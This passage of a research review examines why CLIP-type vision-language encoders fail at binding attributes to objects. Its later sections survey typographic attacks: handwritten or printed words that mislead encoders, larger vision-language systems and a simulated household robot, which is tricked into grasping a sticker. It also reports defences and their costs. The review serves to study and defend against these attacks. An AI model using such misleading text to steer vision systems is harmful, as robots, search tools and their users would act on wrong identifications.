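$$(\mathbf{t}_1-\mathbf{t}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{i}_1+\mathbf{i}_2)\quad\text{and}\quad(\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{t}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{i}_1-\mathbf{i}_2)$$

The top expression measures how far the right pairings outscore the wrong ones. The other two measure a general preference for one caption, whatever the picture, and for one picture, whatever the caption. A model that scores the right pairings only slightly higher but has a strong general preference will nearly always fail. Thrush and colleagues found that most models had a group score of zero when both photographs came from the same series, which suggests that these models chose the same photograph or caption every time.

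Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 per cent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent contained unusual text.

### The grass is eating the horse

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. Each case has one picture, the correct caption and one or more rearranged captions. The paper also introduced NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on batches that included, for each picture, a rearranged caption and similar-looking pictures.

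| What changes | Example of a wrong caption | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order (COCO) | Four reorderings of the caption | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order (Flickr30k) | Four reorderings of the caption | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP did better than chance here, but it still accepted many captions that no person would. To find out why earlier tests had missed this, the team shuffled the words of every caption in two standard search tests. Most models found the right picture almost as often as before. They also did nearly as well when the team cut the pictures into nine pieces and rearranged them. Ordinary collections rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can match pictures and captions well without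 using word order, both in these tests and in CLIP's training.

NegCLIP's gains are less impressive than they look. Many of ARO's wrong captions are implausible, so a model could learn to avoid odd sentences without checking the picture. Winoground rules out this shortcut because each caption is right for one of the two photographs. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 CLIP-type models on Winoground. NegCLIP's group score was 8.0 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for CLIP.

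### Where CLIP-type models stand in 2026

Newer models do better on some of these tests. The table gives the results for the original CLIP ViT-B/32 and the best result among the 14 models that Delisle and Perona report in detail.

| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 16.7% | 7.5% | 15.2% (SigLIP-2) |
| ColorSwap, swapped colours | 16.7% | 8.7% | 61.0% (DreamLIP) |
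| SugarCrepe, one picture and two captions | 50.0% | 78.6% | 84.9% (CLoVe) |
| CompoSET, group score | 16.7% | 4.4% | 13.9% (SigLIP-2) |

SugarCrepe's wrong captions are more natural than ARO's, but *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) still calls the benchmark hackable and describes its successor, SugarCrepe++, as more reliable. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, and the model must score both correct captions above the wrong one. CLoVe, which was trained on altered captions, led on SugarCrepe but scored 56.1 per cent on SugarCrepe++, below the original CLIP's 65.5.

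The two pictures in a Winoground pair usually differ in almost everything, so a model might match them to their captions through some incidental difference. To avoid this, for CompoSET, Delisle and Perona used an image generator to make 80 detailed scenes and 1,776 edited copies, each with one change. On average, an edit affected about 8 per cent of the pixels.

Two kinds of edit test separately whether a model detects a colour and whether it binds that colour to an object. When one object changed colour, the 22 models had group scores between 17.2 and 52.4 per cent. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of them scored 5.8 per cent or less. Delisle and Perona conclude that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but a general preference for one caption could also explain such low scores. In CLIP, the embeddings of the original and edited pictures had an average cosine of 0.986,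 so their difference is only about a twelfth as long as their sum. Even a slight preference for one caption could therefore outweigh the correct match between pictures and captions. The gap in scores between the two kinds of edit is better evidence of poor binding, since both used the same scenes and scoring.

DreamLIP, the exception, reached 18.6 per cent on exchanged colours. It was trained on detailed captions written by another model, so richer captions may help with binding.

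Models that take a picture and a question together can do better than CLIP. On 200 CompoSET examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 12.0 and 13.0 per cent. Stronger models of this kind were already available at the time of the test. The comparison with CLIP is loose, because these models chose between two options instead of scoring each image-text pair.

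### Adding up a red cube and a blue sphere

Suppose that CLIP had a fixed vector for each concept and embedded a caption by adding the vectors up. These vectors are invented:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Blue | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Cube | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Sphere | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |

"A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" both give the vector (0, 0, 2, −2), because the order of addition makes no difference. No picture could therefore match one caption better than the other, however good the image encoder is.

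Multiplying before adding avoids this. If the vector for "red cube" is red times cube, entry by entry, the two captions become

$$\text{red}\times\text{cube}+\text{blue}\times\text{sphere}=(2,-2,0,0)$$

$$\text{blue}\times\text{cube}+\text{red}\times\text{sphere}=(-2,-2,0,0)$$

These are at right angles, so a picture could easily match one and not the other.

CLIP's text embeddings do have a good deal of the additive structure. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximated the embedding of a phrase such as "a red car" as

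$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red car}}\approx\mathbf{u}_0+\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{car}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_0$ is the average over all the phrases in a set. To find the vector for "red", they averaged the embeddings of all phrases containing "red" and subtracted $\mathbf{u}_0$. They call the results "ideal words". These differ from the embeddings of the words themselves. An image generator given the phrase "green house" can treat it as a greenhouse, but the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced houses painted green.

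MIT-States is a set of photographs whose labels pair an attribute with an object. Replacing 28,175 full prompts with 360 ideal words raised CLIP's accuracy on the whole label from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent. The additive approximation therefore keeps most of what CLIP uses to classify such pictures, though CLIP is poor at the task with either method.

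This is good evidence that CLIP can recombine an attribute with an object. But the same structure prevents binding when there are two objects. If it held exactly, then

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red cube}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue sphere}}=\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue cube}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{red sphere}}$$

and for any picture, the scores of the two phrases on the left would add up to the same total as those on the right. CLIP could then never rank both objects in the picture above both of the wrong combinations. Trager and colleagues prove that exact additivity is equivalent to the model treating colour and shape as independent once it has the picture. That is reasonable for a picture of one car. In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the colour depends on which shape one asks about. Whatever CLIP knows about binding must lie in the part of the embedding that the sum leaves out.

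### Can one embedding do everything?

Kang and colleagues argue that this problem affects every model of CLIP's design. They set out four groups of conditions that an ideal CLIP would meet, which include these:

| Ability | What the embeddings must do |
|---|---|
| Objects | A picture of a cube and a sphere is closer to "cube" than to "cone" |
| Attributes | A red cube with a blue sphere has a different embedding from a blue cube with a red sphere |
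| Positions | The same objects in a different arrangement have a different embedding |
| Negation | "Not a cube" and "not a sphere" are more alike than "cube" and "sphere" |

They argue that an embedding space that meets the conditions for objects cannot also meet the others. For attributes, they reason that a picture of two objects should be as close as possible to each of them and far from everything else, which puts its embedding along the sum of the two objects' embeddings. An attribute should move an object's embedding only slightly, mainly towards the text embedding of that attribute. Adding the embeddings of a slightly red cube and a slightly blue sphere then gives the same result as adding those of a slightly blue cube and a slightly red sphere.

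For negation, the conditions require the embedding of "not a cube" to be the exact opposite of the one for "cube". But reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a cube" and "not a sphere" would be exactly as similar as "cube" and "sphere". The two negated phrases should be more similar, because both describe nearly everything.

The argument about attributes assumes more than the conditions, which require only that some similarities be higher than others. Its first step uses the embedding that maximises a particular sum, but an embedding slightly away from that maximum could also meet the conditions and still differ between the two scenes. The second step assumes that, apart from random noise, adding "red" shifts the embeddings of a cube and a sphere in the same direction, which rules out the kind of multiplication shown above.

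Lo (2026) makes this objection precise in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. Lo formalizes the conditions for objects and attributes separately from the earlier work and proves that embeddings can satisfy them, even with only twice as many entries as a scene has objects. Any proof that such embeddings are impossible must therefore add an assumption. Lo's result doesn't cover positions or negation.

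Kang's team proposes computing the cosine between every word piece in the caption and every patch of the picture, instead of comparing a single embedding of each. This gives a table of similarities. When a term such as "left of" has no visible counterpart, the method replaces its row with a fixed random pattern. A small network then learns to score the whole table. The results below are for CLIP ViT-B/16 and for the version whose scoring network was trained on COCO photographs.

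| Test | Chance | CLIP | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of natural objects | 50.0% | 63.1% | 95.7% |
| Colours and shapes in rendered scenes | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Positions (WhatsUp) | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Negation (NegBench) | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The gains are large for positions but small for negation. They don't prove the theory, because the scoring network was also trained on deliberately confusing captions and CLIP was not. The method also gives up an advantage of CLIP, which lets a search engine store one embedding per picture and compare it with any new query.

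### Information that the comparison loses

Kang and colleagues also predict that a new projection of CLIP's embeddings can't solve the problem. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports an experiment that contradicts this. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied each text embedding by a single matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. On rendered scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one 58 per cent of the time without the matrix, which is close to chance, and 95 per cent of the time with it. No matrix could have achieved this if scenes with swapped colours had identical image embeddings. On the SugarCrepe captions with swapped words, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 per cent.

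Their linear probes support the same conclusion, but the scores need a careful baseline. In the rendered scenes, a probe on the image embedding named a given object's colour with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 12 per cent for guessing. The team also trained encoders to register which colours were present without linking them to objects, and probes on those still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. Much of a high score can therefore come from an embedding that was never trained to link colours to objects.

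A visual search task gives stronger evidence that CLIP's image embeddings encode which colour belongs to which shape. Some pictures contained only green spheres and red cubes, while others also had one red sphere. Both kinds of picture contained the same colours and shapes, so only the combination was new. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. CLIP's usual method of comparing images with captions did no better than chance.

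Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the embedding of a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. For rendered pictures, such sums accounted for 75 to 84 per cent of the variation between embeddings, depending on the dataset and on whether the vectors reflected an object's position. Replacing one object's vector with another's gave an embedding that matched the scene with that object replaced.

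The vector for "red cube" is harder to predict from "red" and "cube". A simple network could not learn to make this prediction, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encoders effectively memorise each combination separately. If the image and text encoders memorise them differently, their vectors won't match for combinations they haven't learned. This would explain why each encoder distinguishes the scenes but the cosine similarity between image and text vectors doesn't.

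Matching parts of a picture to parts of its caption also helps. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) cut each picture into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases such as "red cube", then averaged each phrase's similarity to its best-matching crop. On rendered scenes with swapped colours, this raised CLIP's group score from 1.5 to 76.5 per cent. The score for swapped sizes rose only from 0.2 to 4.7 per cent, and the score for quantities fell slightly. Cropping links the colour to the object, because a crop that shows only the cube contains no other object the colour could belong to. The result shows that CLIP can recognise a red cube on its own, which is a weaker ability than representing the whole scene correctly.

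Lo's analysis of the loss explains why ordinary training leaves the encoders misaligned. If one caption in a million were a rearrangement of the right one (an invented rate), about 3 per cent of pictures in a batch of 32,768 would be compared with such a caption. Failing to tell the two captions apart adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for that picture, so perfect binding would lower the average loss by only about 0.02. In the earlier example of the mug with a slogan, recognising the mug lowered the loss by about 7. Lo proves a similar bound for a simpler loss that uses one wrong caption at a time, and shows that even completely reversed binding would raise the loss very little.

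This suggests that the failure comes more from training than from design. Uselis and colleagues trained small models of the same two-encoder type from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough different combinations in the training data, the models correctly matched objects they had never seen by multiplying concepts together, much as in the example above. No one has yet shown this for a model trained on ordinary web captions.

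### What it takes to have a concept

Whether any of this counts as reasoning with concepts depends on the definition of a concept. Kang and colleagues take their definition from psychological theories in which the mind represents objects and spatial relations as symbols and combines them into scenes. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) lists further requirements, for example that a concept can be learned from a few examples, generalises, and has causal relations with other concepts.

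In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard, arguing that thought depends on structure as well as associations. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts use the same parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still can't do this the way humans can.

CLIP meets the requirement of grouping, but so do models trained without captions. CLIP also generalises well, as its zero-shot classification shows. Trager's team added new concepts using five photographs for each. To find pictures of one particular shirt, they took the average embedding of its photographs, subtracted the average for shirts in general, and added the difference to the embedding of a sentence about someone wearing a shirt. The right picture ranked higher with this method than with one that trained a new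 word for each item. However, the researchers did the arithmetic themselves, and CLIP's own training used far more than a few examples.

The evidence on recombination is mixed. CLIP can combine a colour with a single object, even in rare pairings. With two objects, the comparison that produces its answers mostly ignores which colour belongs to which object. This is a failure by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, since a system that can match "a red cube and a blue sphere" should match "a blue cube and a red sphere" just as reliably. The evidence is weaker still for relations such as "left of", as the fruit tests also suggested.

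None of these experiments shows CLIP using a concept to make an inference. CLIP outputs a similarity score and has no further step in which one conclusion could lead to another. Negation is about the simplest test of whether a concept has logical consequences, because "not a yellow coat" should rule out yellow coats. Kang and colleagues report that search engines built on CLIP return pictures of yellow coats for that query.

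## Written text in real photographs and larger systems

People use CLIP-type encoders in search engines, and also in systems that answer questions about pictures and in robots that look for objects. A written label could mislead these systems too. Most of the attacks described so far used words that researchers digitally added to pictures, and the collections of real photographs, such as Materzyńska's, had little variety.

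### Handwritten notes beside objects

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs that nine people took with different smartphones in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. They cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including traffic terms such as "no left turn". Each note has its word written on it once, whereas Goh's team wrote the word eight times across each picture in 2021.

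The team also made two edited copies of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a computer font, using the original ink colour. The scene and the note stay the same, so any difference in accuracy between the copies must come from the writing.

In one test, 99 CLIP-type models had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and a computer font by 36.

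Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer-written text is a good stand-in for handwriting. However, it caused somewhat more errors than handwriting among models that were right more than 90 per cent of the time without writing. On average, these models misclassified 359 of the photographs with handwriting. When the same words were added in a computer font, they misclassified 341 of those photographs and 154 others. Tests with added text therefore catch most of the photographs on which handwriting misleads a model, but they overstate how often it does so.

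### Which encoders the notes mislead

The average hides large differences between models. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Training data | No writing | Handwriting | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
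| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/32, briefly trained | CommonPool | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

Guessing between two labels would give 50 per cent accuracy. RN50x4, the model whose neurons Goh's team studied, chose the handwritten word about two thirds of the time. OpenAI's models did much worse than the others at every size, and across all 99 models the number of parameters had no noticeable relation to accuracy.

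The model in the last row was trained on only 128 million examples. Park and colleagues found that CLIP models start to read after about 200 million, so this one probably can't read the notes. Thirteen of the 99 models were trained on 128 million examples or fewer, and the writing hardly affected any of them. The average drop for handwriting among the other 86 is about 30 points.

The training data also matters. CommonPool is a large, mostly unfiltered collection of web images and captions. A ViT-B/16 trained on about a billion examples from it was right on 88.7 per cent of the photographs containing handwritten words. The same design, with the same amount of training, was right on only 71.2 per cent when its training data was limited to the image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave the highest cosine similarity. This supports the earlier suggestion that filtering data with a model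 sensitive to written text makes later models more sensitive to it.

Comparisons between CommonPool and LAION are less clear because the LAION-2B version of this model was trained on about 34 billion examples, and this longer training could account for much of its lower accuracy.

The encoder's design had smaller effects. With the same training data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8 per cent and CLIP models 69.0. Vision transformers that cut the image into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, possibly because small patches preserve letter shapes better. Larger notes also caused more errors.

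In all these tests, the written word was one of the two labels, so matching by spelling alone could explain the errors, as with the "iPod" label.

### A robot that picks up the label

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested in a simulated home whether printed labels can change what a household robot picks up. They used HomeRobot, an existing program that finds a requested object and moves it to a given place. They report that writing does not mislead HomeRobot's own object detector. They added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on encoders like it, so the results apply only to the modified program.

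In this version, the detector marks each object it finds, and CLIP compares that part of the picture with the name of the requested object. If the best match has a cosine similarity above 0.28, the program records it as the requested object in a three-dimensional map of the home. Without stickers, requested objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25.

Without the attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed another 49 only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested it on these 59 tasks so that they could attribute any change to the attack. They printed the requested object's name on a sticker and placed the sticker where the robot would pass it before reaching the real object.

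The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 trials (67.8 per cent). In 37 of these, it picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife that stood in front of a partly hidden sticker. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33, it carried the object to the right place but failed to put it down, a problem it also had before the attack.

In most of these trials, then, CLIP matched a picture of a word with the same word in the prompt, rather than mistaking one household object for another. In Lin's tests of OpenAI's CLIP, the average cosine similarity for such pairs was above the robot's threshold. The three knives are more like the labelled apple, because the writing changed how CLIP classified a different object.

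The error occurs when CLIP scores the picture, and the map then stores it. The robot sometimes explored for several more seconds before returning to the stored position, and it never checked the object again before grasping it. Iranmanesh and Liu propose adding such a check, but the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so running the same CLIP model again would probably give the same result. They also propose treating any object with printed text on it as unverified, which addresses the cause more directly.

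### The same encoder with a language model

The robot uses CLIP's score directly. In a large vision-language model, a language model receives the encoder's output and writes the answer, so it could correct or repeat the encoder's mistake.

*SCAM* allows a direct comparison, because all the LLaVA systems it tested use the same OpenAI encoder. The systems chose between the same two labels as the encoder alone, but received them in a written question.

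| System | No writing | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |

The largest system avoided most of the errors that the encoder makes on its own, so the encoder's output must still contain a good deal of information about the object that a language model can use. Westerhoff and colleagues credit the size of the language model, but the systems also use different language models, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters brought no improvement. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a family of Google models, fell from 58.1 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 52.0 per cent at 12 billion, then rose to 81.7 per cent at 27 billion. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 91.1 per cent of the handwritten photographs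 and GPT-4o on 96.8 per cent.

Giving LLaVA-1.5 a better encoder did not make it more accurate on the handwritten photographs. The team built a version with an encoder that by itself scored 74.8 per cent on them, but the new system scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.7 for the original. It was also less accurate without writing, so the writing reduced both systems' accuracy by about the same amount, 44 and 42 points. This suggests that the encoder is not the main cause of the errors, though the team tried only one replacement, with one small language model and no tuning.

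The team also tried adding a warning to the question, "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks", but the systems remained about as easy to mislead. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had found that a similar instruction improved LLaVA-1.5's answers on a different set of pictures.

### Questions that require reading

All these tests count the written word as the wrong answer, so a system that can't read has an advantage. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, argue that such tests have led researchers to develop defences that suppress reading, although a self-driving car, for instance, has to both recognise pedestrians and read signs.

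Their benchmark has two kinds of question about the same photograph. In one, the model picks which of four objects the photograph shows. In the other, it has to read something in the photograph, such as a brand name. Each question comes with the original photograph and attacked versions, which have misleading text added. For the object question, the added word names one of the three wrong options. For the reading question, a language model wrote a plausible false answer, such as "Go" for a "Stop" sign, and the team placed it away from the real text. The evaluation set has 3,166 photographs.

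| System | Object, original | Object, attacked | Reading, original | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL reads text much better than LLaVA-1.5, but added words mislead it more often on the object questions. Its accuracy was also lower when the added word named a closely related object (58.0 per cent) than when it named a distantly related one (71.5 per cent). Lemesle and colleagues had found no such effect of similarity in CLIP.

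Waseda and colleagues then fine-tuned the systems in two ways. Training only on object questions about attacked photographs raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on them to 98.7 per cent, but lowered its reading score on the original photographs from 84.0 to 68.5. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the reading score fell from 54.5 to 15.3. After this training, the smaller LLaVA answered "computer monitor" when asked for a computer's brand. A test with only object questions would have shown the improvement but not the loss in reading ability.

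Training on an equal mixture of object and reading questions avoided most of this loss. Qwen3-VL again reached 98.7 per cent on object questions about attacked photographs. Its reading scores were 84.1 on the original photographs and 85.1 on the attacked ones.

These systems may have learned a simpler shortcut instead of learning when to read. The word added for an object question always names a wrong option, so a system could learn to rule out whichever option appears in the picture. A system that merely ignored the writing should do equally well with and without added words, but after the mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL was right on 98.0 per cent of the original photographs and 99.2 per cent of those with the most closely related words. In the reading questions, the false answers always had white letters with a black outline, so a system could learn to skip text in that style.

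The team also retrained parts of Qwen2.5-VL separately on the mixture:

| Part retrained | Object, attacked | Reading, original | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Image encoder | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Language model | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Both | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Retraining the language model was enough, even though the encoder's output did not change. Ruling out the written option can't by itself explain this result, because three options remain. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the information needed to name the object, but before retraining, the language model often relied on the written word instead. In LLaVA-1.5, retraining only the encoder raised accuracy on attacked objects from 73.7 to 83.8 per cent but lowered the reading score from 49.5 to 41.7.

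This may explain why switching off text-related heads in the encoder works well for CLIP but adds less than two points in larger systems. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* also found that many heads in such systems take part in reading, so removing a few may leave many others.

### Results from 2026

Added words still mislead many recent open systems. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested several on questions from *Read or Ignore?* about objects in images with misleading words added. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Without a defence, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 70.1 per cent correctly and the 30-billion-parameter version 65.0 per cent. Two InternVL3.5 models scored 58.2 and 53.1 per cent, and two Gemma 3 models scored 44.4 and 48.2 per cent.

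Simple notes no longer mislead some systems much, but better-chosen text still does. In August, Lu and colleagues compared the SCAM photographs of handwritten notes with two harder collections. A planning program chose words and positions to suit the scene in one collection, and a vision-language model chose the misleading text in the other. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| System | Handwritten notes | Text that suits the scene | Text chosen by a model |
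|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The questions also differ between collections, so the misleading text may not explain all of the difference between the columns. But on a sample drawn equally from the three collections, two of the open systems averaged 88.9 per cent without the misleading text and 57.1 per cent with it. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest system in the table, dates from 2025, and neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

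Lu and colleagues used the same sample to find out which properties of the text matter. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font or contrast, raised average accuracy only from 57.1 to 64.6 per cent. Deleting them, scrambling them or replacing them with a neutral word such as "object" raised it to 86.6 per cent, so the wording matters much more than its appearance. But scrambling a word destroys both its spelling and its meaning, so these results don't separate their effects.

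In a further experiment, the effect of a written word depended on whether it was relevant to the question. For example, a colour word in the picture can change the answer to a question about the colour of a cloth. The two systems tested were 10 to 12 points more accurate when a relevant word fitted the picture than when it didn't. For irrelevant words, this made little difference. The image encoder never receives the question, so the language model must contribute to these errors.

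*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder instead. The encoder can then represent either the object or the writing in the same picture, depending on the instruction. Ordinary encoders correctly classified 48.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures with a misleading text sticker in the middle, and the encoder instructed to ignore text did better.

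Even a defence that leaves the model unchanged can make it worse at reading text. Lu's method compares the model's answers for two edited copies of the picture. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5 per cent of its original score on ordinary questions about signs and other text. With a single edited copy, and so no answers to compare, it kept 40.5 per cent.
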